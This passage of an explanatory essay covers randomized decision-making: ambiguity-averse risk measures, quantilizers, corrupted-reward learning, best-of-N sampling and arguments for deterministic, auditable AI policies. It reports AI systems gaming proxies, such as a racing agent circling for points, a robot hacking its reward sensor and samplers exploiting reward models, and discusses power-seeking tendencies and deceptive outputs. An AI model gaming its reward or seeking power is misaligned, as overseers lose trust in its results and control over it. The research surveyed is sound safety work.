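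*ρ*(*θF* + (1 − *θ*)*G*) ≥ min{*ρ*(*F*), *ρ*(*G*)}.

Delage and colleagues show that a risk measure gives an agent no reason to randomize if and only if it never rates a draw between two options as less risky than the safer of the two. Icard's condition was stronger, since it required a mixture to be worth no more than the average of its parts. Expected utility meets the weaker condition, and so do many measures that banks and investors use, including the mean-variance measure and the common measures of tail risk.

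Some measures fail it, including the mean semi-variance, which is minus the average result plus a penalty for results below the average, equal to their average squared shortfall. Delage and colleagues give the example of a manager who can choose one of five projects, each with a low and a high result that are equally likely. The last column of the table is for a second version of the problem, in which those chances are uncertain.

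| Project | Low result ($ million) | High result ($ million) | Average | Mean semi-variance | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | −0.53 | 0.43 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | 1.13 | −0.10 |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | 3.30 | −0.51 |

Project 2 has the lowest risk of the five, at −0.53. But if the manager chooses at random, taking project 1 with probability 0.81 and project 4 with probability 0.19, the risk falls to −0.69. The average result is about the same as for project 2, and the penalty for low results drops from 0.38 to 0.24. However, the random choice has nearly a one in ten chance of losing $100,000, while project 2 never loses money, so a manager might reasonably conclude that the risk measure is flawed.

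### The same projects with uncertain odds

The case for a random draw is stronger when the probabilities are unknown. In the second version of the example, the manager knows only that the chances of the low results may differ from 1/2 and that the total amount of bad luck is limited. An adversary could make any one of projects 3, 4 and 5 certain to have its low result, but that would use up all the bad luck. The manager wants the highest worst-case average.

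If the manager makes a fixed choice, the unknown probabilities may be the worst possible ones for that project. The best fixed choice is therefore project 1, whose worst-case average is $0.50 million. The best random choice draws projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. Its worst-case average is $1.48 million, although each of the three projects would have a negative worst-case average as a fixed choice.

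As with the airport patrols, the probabilities make the adversary's options almost equally good. At even odds, the draw averages about $2.31 million. Spoiling project 3 lowers this by 0.47 × ½ × $3.55 million, or about $0.83 million, and spoiling project 4 or 5 lowers it by about $0.82 million.

This guarantee applies to the average result. If the adversary spoils project 3, the draw loses money nearly three-quarters of the time, though never more than $510,000. Its occasional large gains make up for these losses. Project 1, by contrast, always earns at least $450,000.

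Delage and colleagues prove that something similar is possible under almost any measure that is averse to ambiguity, meaning that it judges each option by the worst probability distribution on a list of plausible ones. If such a measure satisfies a mild continuity condition, and a sure extra dollar reduces risk by a dollar, then there is a problem in which choosing at random beats every fixed choice. Their example is an urn that may contain balls of *K* colours in any proportion. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the ball has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. As in the trap game, a fixed choice may be certain to lose, but a colour named uniformly at random loses with probability 1/*K*. Naming the colour at random therefore raises the worst-case average from −$1 to $0 with two colours, and to $0.90 with 20.

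The continuity condition means that a tiny chance of losing $1 has only a small effect on the measured risk. A player who cares only about the worst possible result doesn't satisfy it. The draw doesn't help that player, who can still lose however many colours there are.

The theorem shows that such problems exist, but it doesn't imply that most decisions under ambiguity call for a draw. If the measure is convex and the options can be blended, a blend does at least as well as a draw under ambiguity too. Delage and colleagues expect draws to be most useful for indivisible choices, such as where to put a facility or which route a vehicle should take. In 2022, Delage and Saif published bounds on how much a draw can improve such decisions and a method for finding the best draw. *Randomized Robust Price Optimization* (2023) uses a similar method to set prices when a seller is unsure how customers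 will respond.

### Why abide by the draw?

Zollman's objection to the footballer's coin also applies to Raiffa's. Someone whose coin selects red now has a bet on red from an unknown urn, which is what they wanted to avoid. Likewise, if the manager's draw selects project 5, the worst-case average is −$0.51 million, and switching to project 1 would raise it to $0.50 million. But a manager who always switches loses the benefit of the draw, like the officer who keeps redrawing until the patrol is at A.

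The dispute turns on how to combine the coin with the worst case. Let *w* be the chance of winning and *s* the contents of the urn. Someone who evaluates the whole plan before the toss calculates

minₛ ½[*w*(red, *s*) + *w*(black, *s*)] = ½.

Someone who considers each result of the toss separately calculates

½ minₛ *w*(red, *s*) + ½ minₛ *w*(black, *s*) = 0.

The second calculation assumes that the urn is all black if the coin lands on "red" and all red if it lands on "black". That would be correct if an adversary filled the urn after seeing the coin. If someone has already filled the urn, its contents can't depend on the toss, and the first calculation gives the true chance of winning. This is a good argument for committing to the coin before the toss, but a weaker one for following it afterwards, because by then only one of the two worst cases is still relevant, and in that case the chance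 of winning is 0.

Many theorists therefore distinguish between a coin tossed before the state of the world is settled and one tossed afterwards. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, argue that only the later toss provides a hedge, because a person who tosses first always ends up with an ambiguous bet. They add that some people may dislike tossing first. Suppose someone can bet that it will be at least 20°C in Athens, or bet the same about Beijing, but knows little about either city's weather. If a coin decides which bet they get, they have to think about both cities instead of one, and their bet is still ambiguous. In Akita and Nakamura's model, thinking about more unknowns takes more mental effort, so this person would rather just pick a city.

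An agent who wants the hedge can arrange things so that it can't back out. Delage and colleagues suggest that the manager could ask a third party to carry out the draw, sign a contract with a penalty for ignoring it, or announce the plan in advance, putting her reputation at stake. They would not argue with someone who rejects any risk measure that creates the temptation to back out. But they point out that people routinely use such risk measures, and that those who do so without considering a draw may be doing worse by their own standards than they could.

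The health agency that divides its patients between two treatments doesn't need a commitment device, because its division is still a hedge after every patient has been assigned a treatment. Moving patients from one treatment to the other would only increase its maximum regret. The need for a commitment device arises when a single random draw determines the agent's whole action.

Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, offers a reason to obey a coin even when there is no ambiguity. People tend to feel less responsible for a bad result if they left the choice to a coin, and so feel less regret. Suppose a diner is 51 per cent sure that restaurant A is the better of two, and that the better one is worth 10 and the other 5. Tossing a coin instead of choosing A lowers the expected value of the meal by only 0.05, so even a slight reduction in painful feelings could make up for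 it. A Bayesian can accept this argument by counting those feelings as part of the outcome.

### What people choose in the laboratory

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) tested whether people want Raiffa's hedge when someone else carries it out. Participants could bet on white from an urn with 49 white balls and 51 red ones, or on green or yellow from an urn with an unknown mixture of the two. Some participants had a fourth option, in which a third party would toss a coin after the balls were drawn and bet on green or yellow accordingly. This option wins with probability 0.50, slightly better than the 0.49 for white.

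Some participants also watched short videos that gave no new facts about the bets. One video explained that the coin has a 50 per cent chance of winning whichever ball comes out of the unknown urn. The other explained that, whichever way the coin lands, nobody can say what the chance of winning is. Participants without the fourth option heard the same arguments about an imaginary coin toss.

| Options and videos | White | Green or yellow | Coin |
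|---|---|---|---|
| No coin option, no video | 45% | 55% | – |
| No coin option, both videos | 58% | 42% | – |
| Coin option, no video | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| Coin option, first video only | 29% | 4% | 67% |
| Coin option, second video only | 41% | 18% | 41% |
| Coin option, both videos | 23% | 21% | 55% |

When the coin was available, only about a quarter of participants chose it without seeing a video, but more than half did after hearing both arguments. When it wasn't available, 58 per cent of those who heard both arguments bet on white. Kuzmics and colleagues infer that up to 35 per cent of people (58 minus 23) dislike ambiguity and would value a device that tosses the coin and places the bet for them, because they can't commit to an imaginary toss.

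The remaining 23 per cent bet on white even though the coin gave a better chance of winning and came after the balls, so no standard theory of ambiguity aversion explains their choice. It may have been a mistake, but it reduced their chance of winning by only one percentage point. The groups were also small, with 44 to 60 people each, and the researchers decided to compare the groups with and without the coin option only after seeing the data.

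Other experiments leave it unclear how common a preference for randomising is. Delage and colleagues cite studies in which people deliberately chose at random, others in which they seemed to do so by mistake, and others in which they avoided it.

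## Drawing from trusted behaviour when the objective may be wrong

The manager with five projects didn't know the odds, but she knew she wanted profit, whereas the designers of an AI system may not be able to state exactly what they want. Researchers once trained a program to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. The score was a proxy, something measurable that usually rises and falls with what the designers care about. The harder a program searches for high scores, the more likely it is to find an action that scores well without achieving what the designers want.

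Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a remedy in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer ranks actions by the proxy and draws at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a base distribution, which the designers trust to be fairly safe, instead of taking the best action. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, suggests weighting each action by how likely a person would be to take it. The ranking lets the system do better than a typical person, and the base distribution makes it unlikely to take actions that people rarely take.

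### How the draw limits harm

A quantilizer ranks the actions from the highest score to the lowest and keeps only those at the top whose base probabilities add up to *q*. If the last action would take the total above *q*, only the part of its probability that fits is counted. The quantilizer then divides the kept probabilities by *q*, so that they add up to 1, and draws an action from the resulting distribution. With *q* = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches 0, it turns into a maximiser restricted to actions with nonzero base probability.

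Taylor's example of a dangerous maximiser is a program that tries to make money on the stock market even if doing so causes a crash. Suppose the proxy is profit, and competent traders choose among four trades with the probabilities in the first row of the table.

| Policy | Earns 10 | Earns 14 | Earns 18 | Earns 50 and causes a crash | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate traders (*q* = 1) | 60% | 30% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 12.0 |
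| *q* = 0.4 | 0 | 75% | 24.975% | 0.025% | 15.0 |
| *q* = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 18.0 |
| *q* = 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 99% | 1% | 18.3 |
| Maximise profit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The crash happens once in 10,000 trades under the base distribution, once in 1,000 at *q* = 0.1 and once in 100 at *q* = 0.01. Reducing *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 makes a crash ten times as likely and adds only 0.3 to the average profit.

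The same limit applies to every action. Write *b*(*a*) for the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. Since *Q*(*a*) is never more than *b*(*a*)/*q*, no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Now suppose that each action has a cost *c*(*a*) that the proxy leaves out. The costs are unknown, but none of them is negative. Then

Σₐ *Q*(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σₐ *b*(*a*) *c*(*a*).

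The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This limit holds even if the designers don't know which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. The quantilizer reaches the limit when the harmful actions have the highest scores, as in the table. If the harmful actions all have low scores, it never takes them.

### The adversary's best reply

One can also treat the hidden costs as moves in a game. The designers trust the base distribution to have an expected cost of at most *C*. An adversary who knows the agent's policy *π* then assigns any non-negative costs that respect this limit. The worst-case expected cost is

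*C* × maxₐ *π*(*a*)/*b*(*a*).

If the largest ratio is *R*, the proof for the quantilizer shows that the expected cost is at most *RC*. The adversary can reach this bound by putting all the cost on the action with the largest ratio and setting it to *C*/*b*(*a*), which makes the expected cost under the base distribution exactly *C*. The adversary targets the action whose probability the agent has raised by the largest factor, rather than the agent's most likely action as in the trap game, because a large cost on an action that is common under the base distribution would push that distribution's expected cost above *C*.

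The maximiser in the table always makes a trade with a base probability of 0.0001, so its ratio is 10,000. If *C* is 0.1, its worst-case expected cost is 1,000, compared with 1 for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. A policy that ever takes an action with a base probability of 0 has no limit on its expected cost.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal in this game, meaning that no other policy with the same worst-case expected cost has a higher average score. Suppose a designer will accept a ratio of at most 1/*q*. Each action then has a maximum probability of *b*(*a*)/*q*. The designer gets the highest average score by giving the best action its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1, which produces the *q*-quantilizer.

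The best value of *q* depends on *C*. In the trading example, with hidden costs in the same units as profit, each policy guarantees its average profit minus *C*/*q*. If *C* is 0.1, *q* = 0.1 gives the best guarantee, 17.0. If *C* is 1, *q* = 0.4 is best and guarantees 12.5. If *C* is 5, the program should imitate the traders, which guarantees 7.0. Designers who can't estimate *C* have no clear way to choose *q*.

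In this example, a program that always made the trade that earns 18 would do almost as well as the draw, with a ratio of 10.01 and an average profit of 18. But suppose that "earns 18" covers 999 different trades, each with a base probability of 0.0001. A program that always made the same one would have a ratio of 10,000, while a program that chose among them at random would still have a ratio of about 10. Random choice therefore matters most when there are many possible actions and each is rare, as is usual for a system that writes text or controls a robot's joints.

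*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends this to a continuous range of actions, where each individual action has a base probability of 0, so no fixed choice has any guarantee. That includes the action chosen by a program that maximises a weighted sum of its score and its similarity to human behaviour, a common way to combine the two aims.

### When the proxy misses benefits

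The guarantee assumes that the proxy's score for an action can be too high but not too low. People's ordinary behaviour may have benefits that nobody thought to measure, and a quantilizer loses those benefits if it filters out the behaviour.

Suppose the trades that earn 10 have a hidden benefit of 100, perhaps because they keep the market stable, and the trades that earn 18 have a hidden cost of 600. These almost cancel under the base distribution, since 0.6 × 100 = 60 and 0.0999 × 600 = 59.9. Someone who looked only at the average results of human traders would see nothing wrong. But the quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 never makes the beneficial trades and nearly always makes the costly ones, so it loses about 599 on average.

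Carey works out which policy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the hidden effects:

| Hidden effects of an action | Policy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Benefits have a known limit, harms have none | A quantilizer, for some *q* |
| Harms have a known limit, benefits have none | Either the maximiser or the imitator |
| Neither has a limit | The imitator |

In the middle case, the maximiser can lose at most the largest possible harm, and the imitator can lose at most the average hidden loss in human behaviour. At least one of these two guarantees is always as good as a quantilizer's. In the last case, every policy except exact imitation can have an unlimited expected loss.

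Hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee even when they have a limit. If no action has a hidden benefit of more than *m*, the guaranteed result falls by a further *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*, which is 9*m* at *q* = 0.1. So the case for a quantilizer is strongest for narrow tasks in which unusual actions could do much more harm than anyone has noticed, but not much more good.

### Ten decisions in a row

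The guarantee can disappear if a system quantilizes each of its decisions separately. Suppose a system makes ten decisions with *q* = 0.01, and a harmful plan requires a particular action at each one. Each action can become 100 times as likely, so the whole plan can become 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, times as likely. If each harmful action has a base probability of 0.01 and the highest score at its step, a person would carry out the plan once in 10²⁰ attempts, while the quantilizer would carry it out every time.

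The system could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-step plans. No plan would then become more than 100 times as likely as it is under the trusted behaviour. But the system would be much less selective, because a factor of 100 over ten steps averages only about 1.58 per step.

In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, extended the guarantee to long tasks in which the system moves between a finite number of states. Kosoy compares the share of time two policies spend in each state, with later steps counting for less, rather than how often they take an action. If *Z*(*s*) is the share of time the system spends in state *s*, and *Z*₀(*s*) is the share under the trusted policy, the worst-case expected cost is *C* times the largest value of *Z*(*s*)/*Z*₀(*s*). For example, if the trusted policy spends 0.1 per cent of its time in a dangerous state, a system with a ratio of at most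 10 can spend at most 1 per cent of its time there, however many steps the task has.

The method requires the cost to be a sum of penalties that depend only on which states the system visits. The cost of the harmful plan doesn't meet this condition if each step is harmless alone. The designers must also know how actions lead from one state to another. A computer can then find the best policy reasonably quickly, and that policy depends only on the current state. Ordinary planning problems of this kind always have a deterministic solution, but Kosoy's version generally needs a randomised one.

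### Tests in three games

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple video games, with a proxy that differed from the real goal.

| Game | Proxy | Real goal | What the maximiser did | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
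| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Carey made each quantilizer by training a neural network to imitate the human games with the highest proxy scores, ranging from the top half to the top hundredth. Carey compared these networks with one that imitated all the human games, and with a program that used trial and error to maximise the proxy.

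The quantilizers did better on the real goal than the maximisers in all three games. Compared with plain imitation, the results were weaker. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with a larger *q* did about the same. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. (The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true only of the maximisers.)

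The theory predicts that quantilizers will do best in Video Pinball, because it was the only one of the three games in which the proxy could not underrate a player. They didn't, and one reason may be that the theory assumes exact knowledge of the base distribution, while a network has to learn from a limited sample. A tenth of the Video Pinball games is only 38 examples.

The success in Hopper is also poor evidence for random choice. Carey's program predicted the probabilities of different movements at each joint and then used the average movement, so it didn't choose one at random. The quantilizer did well because it imitated better players.

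### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider a program that learns from rewards, some of which are wrong. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. If any reward could be wrong in any way, the robot cannot tell whether to trust the reward for standing in the shower or the reward for baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy then has a worst-case regret of at least half the largest possible regret.

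A better result is possible if only a few states have corrupted rewards and good states are common. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and "common" means that for every number *t* in that range, at least a fraction 1 − *t* of the states have a true reward of *t* or more. The program visits every state, chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least *t*, and stays there.

Suppose one state in 1,000 is corrupted. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 32 states qualify, so the program has at most about a 3 per cent chance of choosing the corrupted one. Otherwise it gets a true reward of at least 0.968 at every step. Its average true reward is therefore at least about 0.94 per step, and its regret is at most about 0.06. In general, if a fraction *f* of the states are corrupted, the best threshold is 1 − √*f*, and the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √*f*)². A program that maximises its observed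 reward can have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Everitt and colleagues accept that random choice would achieve nothing if chance alone determined which states were corrupted, as in the top row of the trap game's table. But a maximiser looks for the highest rewards, where errors are likely to be, so its own search tends to lead it to corrupted states, as an adversary would, even if nobody wants to harm it.

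They also show that the kind of randomness matters. Suppose one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and 99 actions lead to a corrupted state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Many learning programs occasionally try a random action, which in this case leads to the corrupted state 99 per cent of the time. Choosing at random between the two states gives the program an even chance of reaching the good one.

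The experiment used a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and the rest had 0.1. Q-learning, a standard method, took a random action 10 per cent of the time. The softmax method was more likely to take actions that looked better, but it didn't always take the best-looking one. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

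| Program | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

A uniform draw among the tiles above the threshold would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. Most results are close to these figures. With one goal tile, the same two tiles are above all three thresholds, so the two low results suggest that the program didn't always draw as the theory requires. The results also varied widely between runs, because a program that drew the corrupted tile stayed there.

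Most real tasks don't let a program collect rewards by staying in one place. Drawing from a list of high-scoring policies may not help either, because they might all get their reward from the same corrupted state. Everitt and colleagues describe a more general quantilizer that chooses among policies whose rewards come from different states. They describe it as suitable only for theory, because its guarantee is often weak and it would have to evaluate every possible policy. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, also presents the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

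### Objections and replies

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Designers can't write down a distribution of safe human actions, but they could train a language model on human writing and ask it how a good person would carry out a task. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers this a natural way to build a quantilizer but sees several dangers. The model might imitate someone who only thinks they are good. If the designers ask for a highly capable person, that person would also have more power to do harm. And as *q* gets smaller, the quantilizer picks outputs that are less typical of people, such as those of a deceptive AI system pretending to be a brilliant biologist. If the model mistakenly gives a probability of one in a million to an output that no person would produce, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.0001 could produce it one time in 100.

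Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer has little advantage over the model it draws from, because whatever makes it more powerful also makes it more dangerous. A commenter on the post replies that the quantilizer is supposed to be safer than a maximiser, not safer than the model. This makes it useful if the model really is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. The commenter thinks an unsafe model is a more serious problem than the filtering.

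A system that only has to do fairly well might decide to build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximiser is very unlikely under the base distribution. If that distribution describes human behaviour, and people would build a maximiser once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000.

A more technical objection compares a quantilizer to a perfect optimiser that can choose only strategies it can describe in about log₂(1/*q*) bits (about 7 bits at *q* = 0.01 and 20 bits at *q* = one in a million). Suppose a pseudo-random program lists strategies in the proportions of the base distribution. The first few million will almost certainly include one from the top millionth. The optimiser can identify that strategy by its position in the list, which takes a little over 20 bits, so it scores about as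 well as the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution gives every short description a fair chance, a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* scores about as well as the optimiser. On this view, quantilizing is no better than restricting how much an AI system can output, an older idea that had not satisfied safety researchers.

This argument shows that the two systems get similar scores, but not that they do similar harm. The optimiser always chooses the same strategy, so an adversary who knows the list can attach all of the hidden harm to that strategy. The comparison also relies on a base distribution that gives any short computer program a fair chance, which nobody has reason to trust. The argument does show how much searching a small *q* allows.

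Other critics argue that quantilizers would still tend to seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a general result about systems whose choices change when their designers change their goal. They illustrate it with the video game Pac-Man, where the player can either die at once or survive and eat a cherry or an apple. For every set of preferences that makes dying the best outcome, swapping the value of dying with that of the cherry or the apple gives two sets that make survival best. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, which keeps more options open. The system doesn't have to be a maximiser to tend to survive, since even a program that chooses among the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three.

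Alex Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that quantilizers have this tendency if their base distribution is uniform. It conjectures the same for any base distribution in which each outcome in the larger set, such as the cherry and the apple, is at least as likely as each outcome in the smaller one. Neither claim covers a base distribution in which seizing power is rare. If people would try it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would try it at most once in 10,000, whatever its goal. The result is a good reason not to use a uniform base distribution, which gives each bizarre action the same probability as each ordinary one.

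### Best-of-*N* sampling

Developers of language models often use best-of-*N* sampling, which resembles quantilizing. The language model generates *N* answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

The system can return an answer only if that answer is among the *N* samples, and the chance of that is at most *N* times the answer's base probability. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most *N* times that of a single sample, the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N*. In the trading example, the best of 100 samples causes a crash about 1 per cent of the time, as does the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01. The quantilizer is more selective, because it always chooses from the top hundredth of the base distribution, while the best of 100 samples falls there only about 63 per cent of the time. A developer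 could get closer to a quantilizer by taking 10,000 samples and choosing at random from the best 100, but this would take 100 times as much computation.

Cost is a drawback of both methods. Jermyn points out that the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/*q*, while the amount of selection, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of 1/*q*, so a thousand samples provide about 10 bits. Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to spend the money on a larger model.

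More samples can also make the answers worse. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on three sets of questions, with *N* up to 512. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of correct answers peaked at 79.3 per cent and then fell to 71.5 per cent. With enough samples, the system found answers that scored highly with the reward model for reasons unrelated to being correct, such as their formatting. The mathematical limit does not help here, because wrong answers are common. Even if a single sample were wrong only 1 per cent of the time, the limit would reach 100 per cent at *N* = 100. It is useful only against harms that are very rare in the base distribution.

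Yu and colleagues reduce the problem by lowering the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network on typical answers to predict some of the reward model's internal calculations. The network's predictions are accurate for answers like those it was trained on and poor for others, so its error indicates how far to trust the reward model. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from each answer's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *N* and at *N* = 512.

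| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Smallest prediction error, ignoring the reward model | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty for unusual answers helped on all three sets, although the researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer without using the reward model worked even better. The reward model's scores were evidently unreliable there, and the penalty could only partly make up for that.

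Yu and colleagues contrast their method with a 2025 proposal that limits how far the distribution of selected answers can move from the base distribution. They consider it too cautious because it discourages all unusual answers equally, including good ones that the reward model scores correctly. Quantilizing has the same disadvantage, since the limit of 1/*q* applies to every action. The penalty is more selective, but it works only if the network can identify unreliable scores. If the reward model overrates an answer that looks typical, the penalty does nothing, while a quantilizer's limit applies whether or not anyone can detect the error.

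Developers can combine the two kinds of protection. Choosing one of *N* independent samples causes at most *N* times the expected harm of taking a single sample, whatever the selection method, even if it uses a penalty. A developer can therefore use the penalty against common errors that a network can detect, and keep *N* small to limit rare harms the network would miss.

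## The case for predictable and auditable conduct

A designer can limit how often a quantilizer does harm, but can't predict which action it will take next. Engineers, lawyers and regulators often need that prediction, which gives them a reason to prefer deterministic policies apart from any difference in expected harm. If an agent always does the same thing in the same situation, the people around it can plan, and investigators can reproduce its failures. Its operator can also treat like cases alike and give a reason for each decision.

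### Colleagues and bystanders

Suppose a warehouse robot and a worker meet in a narrow aisle, and they collide if both choose the same side. The robot keeps to the wall on its right with probability *p*, which is at least 1/2. A worker who knows this takes the opposite side, so they collide with probability 1 − *p*. This probability falls from 1/2 when the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin to zero when it always keeps right.

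Like the adversary in the trap game, the worker predicts the robot's most likely action, but does so to avoid the robot. The chance that they pass safely is therefore the probability of that action. Choosing uniformly at random makes this probability as low as possible, which is why the best policy against an adversary is the worst one among colleagues.

An agent that deals with both adversaries and colleagues can sometimes hide the result of a random draw from its adversaries and tell its colleagues. Airport police, for example, know each morning where ARMOR has put the checkpoints. This works only if the colleagues can keep a secret, and it doesn't help ordinary drivers who want to know which road will be slow.

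When there is no adversary and the designer knows how actions affect the world, a deterministic policy can perform as well as any random one, because ordinary planning problems always have a deterministic solution. Grand-Clément calls deterministic policies the simplest and the easiest to implement. Engineers who train a controller by trial and error often let it act at random while it learns, then turn the randomness off when they deploy it.

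A limit on average risk doesn't by itself justify randomness. Suppose a delivery drone must keep its average crash risk to at most 1 in 1,000 per trip. The fast route takes 10 minutes and has a crash risk of 2 in 1,000, while the slow route takes 20 minutes and has no risk. If the drone has to fly the same route every time, it must take the slow one. Alternating between the routes cuts the average trip to 15 minutes and just meets the limit. Choosing by a fair coin gives the same averages, but people on the ground no longer know where the drone will be. The coin is useful only if the drone can't keep track of its trips, like the absent-minded driver, or if someone is waiting to intercept it.

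Industries where a failure can kill many people have long preferred predictable machines. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. The paper adopts a principle from such industries that a good average isn't enough if the results vary too much to predict.

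### Reasons and like cases

According to Grand-Clément, random treatment rules are hard to explain, partly because they mean "delegating part of the decision to a generator of random numbers". A doctor who follows a fixed rule can tell a patient that people with her test results get drug A because it works better for them. Under a randomised rule, the doctor can explain why both drugs are reasonable and why the hospital draws between them, but the only reason this patient got drug A and the one in the next bed got drug B is a random number.

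Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's customer service agent that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. If one customer gets a refund and another in the same circumstances doesn't, the airline may damage its reputation or lose a lawsuit. A fixed rule could have treated both customers alike, and the inconsistency didn't benefit the airline.

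Sometimes no rule can treat like cases alike. If a hospital has one free bed and two equally ill patients, one will go without. A fixed rule has to separate them by something irrelevant, such as their surnames, and people whose surnames come late in the alphabet would lose every time. A lottery at least gives both patients the same chance. The demand for equal treatment is therefore a strong objection to random refunds but a weak one to allocating something scarce at random.

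The health agency that divided its patients between an old treatment and a new one is a harder case, because treating everyone alike would have raised its maximum regret.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system is working. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the Act puts the same duty on providers.

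These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment published that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and machinery.

Article 12 neither bans random choice nor mentions random seeds, the numbers an engineer would need to replay a draw. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must log when they were used, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* points out. Technical standards may eventually fill the gap, but according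 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had come out by then, and it dealt with quality management.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act raises a difficulty for operators who randomise. If a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has a significant adverse effect on someone, that person has a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". An operator could explain that a system found 50 applicants equally suitable and chose 10 of them at random. The article doesn't specify whether that is enough for a rejected applicant who wants to know why someone else got the job.

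### The cost of testing

Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent does something harmful on one particular input. If the policy is deterministic, one run settles the question. If the policy is randomised and causes harm with probability *p*, the chance that *n* separate runs are all clean is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

After *n* clean runs, the tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 0.05. For small *p*, the chance is close to *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 0.05 when *np* is about 3. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. The approximation is poor when *n* is very small, so the table uses the exact formula.

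| Clean runs | Failure rates ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 30 | Above 9.5% |
| 300 | Above 1% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

A tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure on a single input to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 for that input. If one run fails, the tester needs about 47,000 runs in all to reach the same conclusion.

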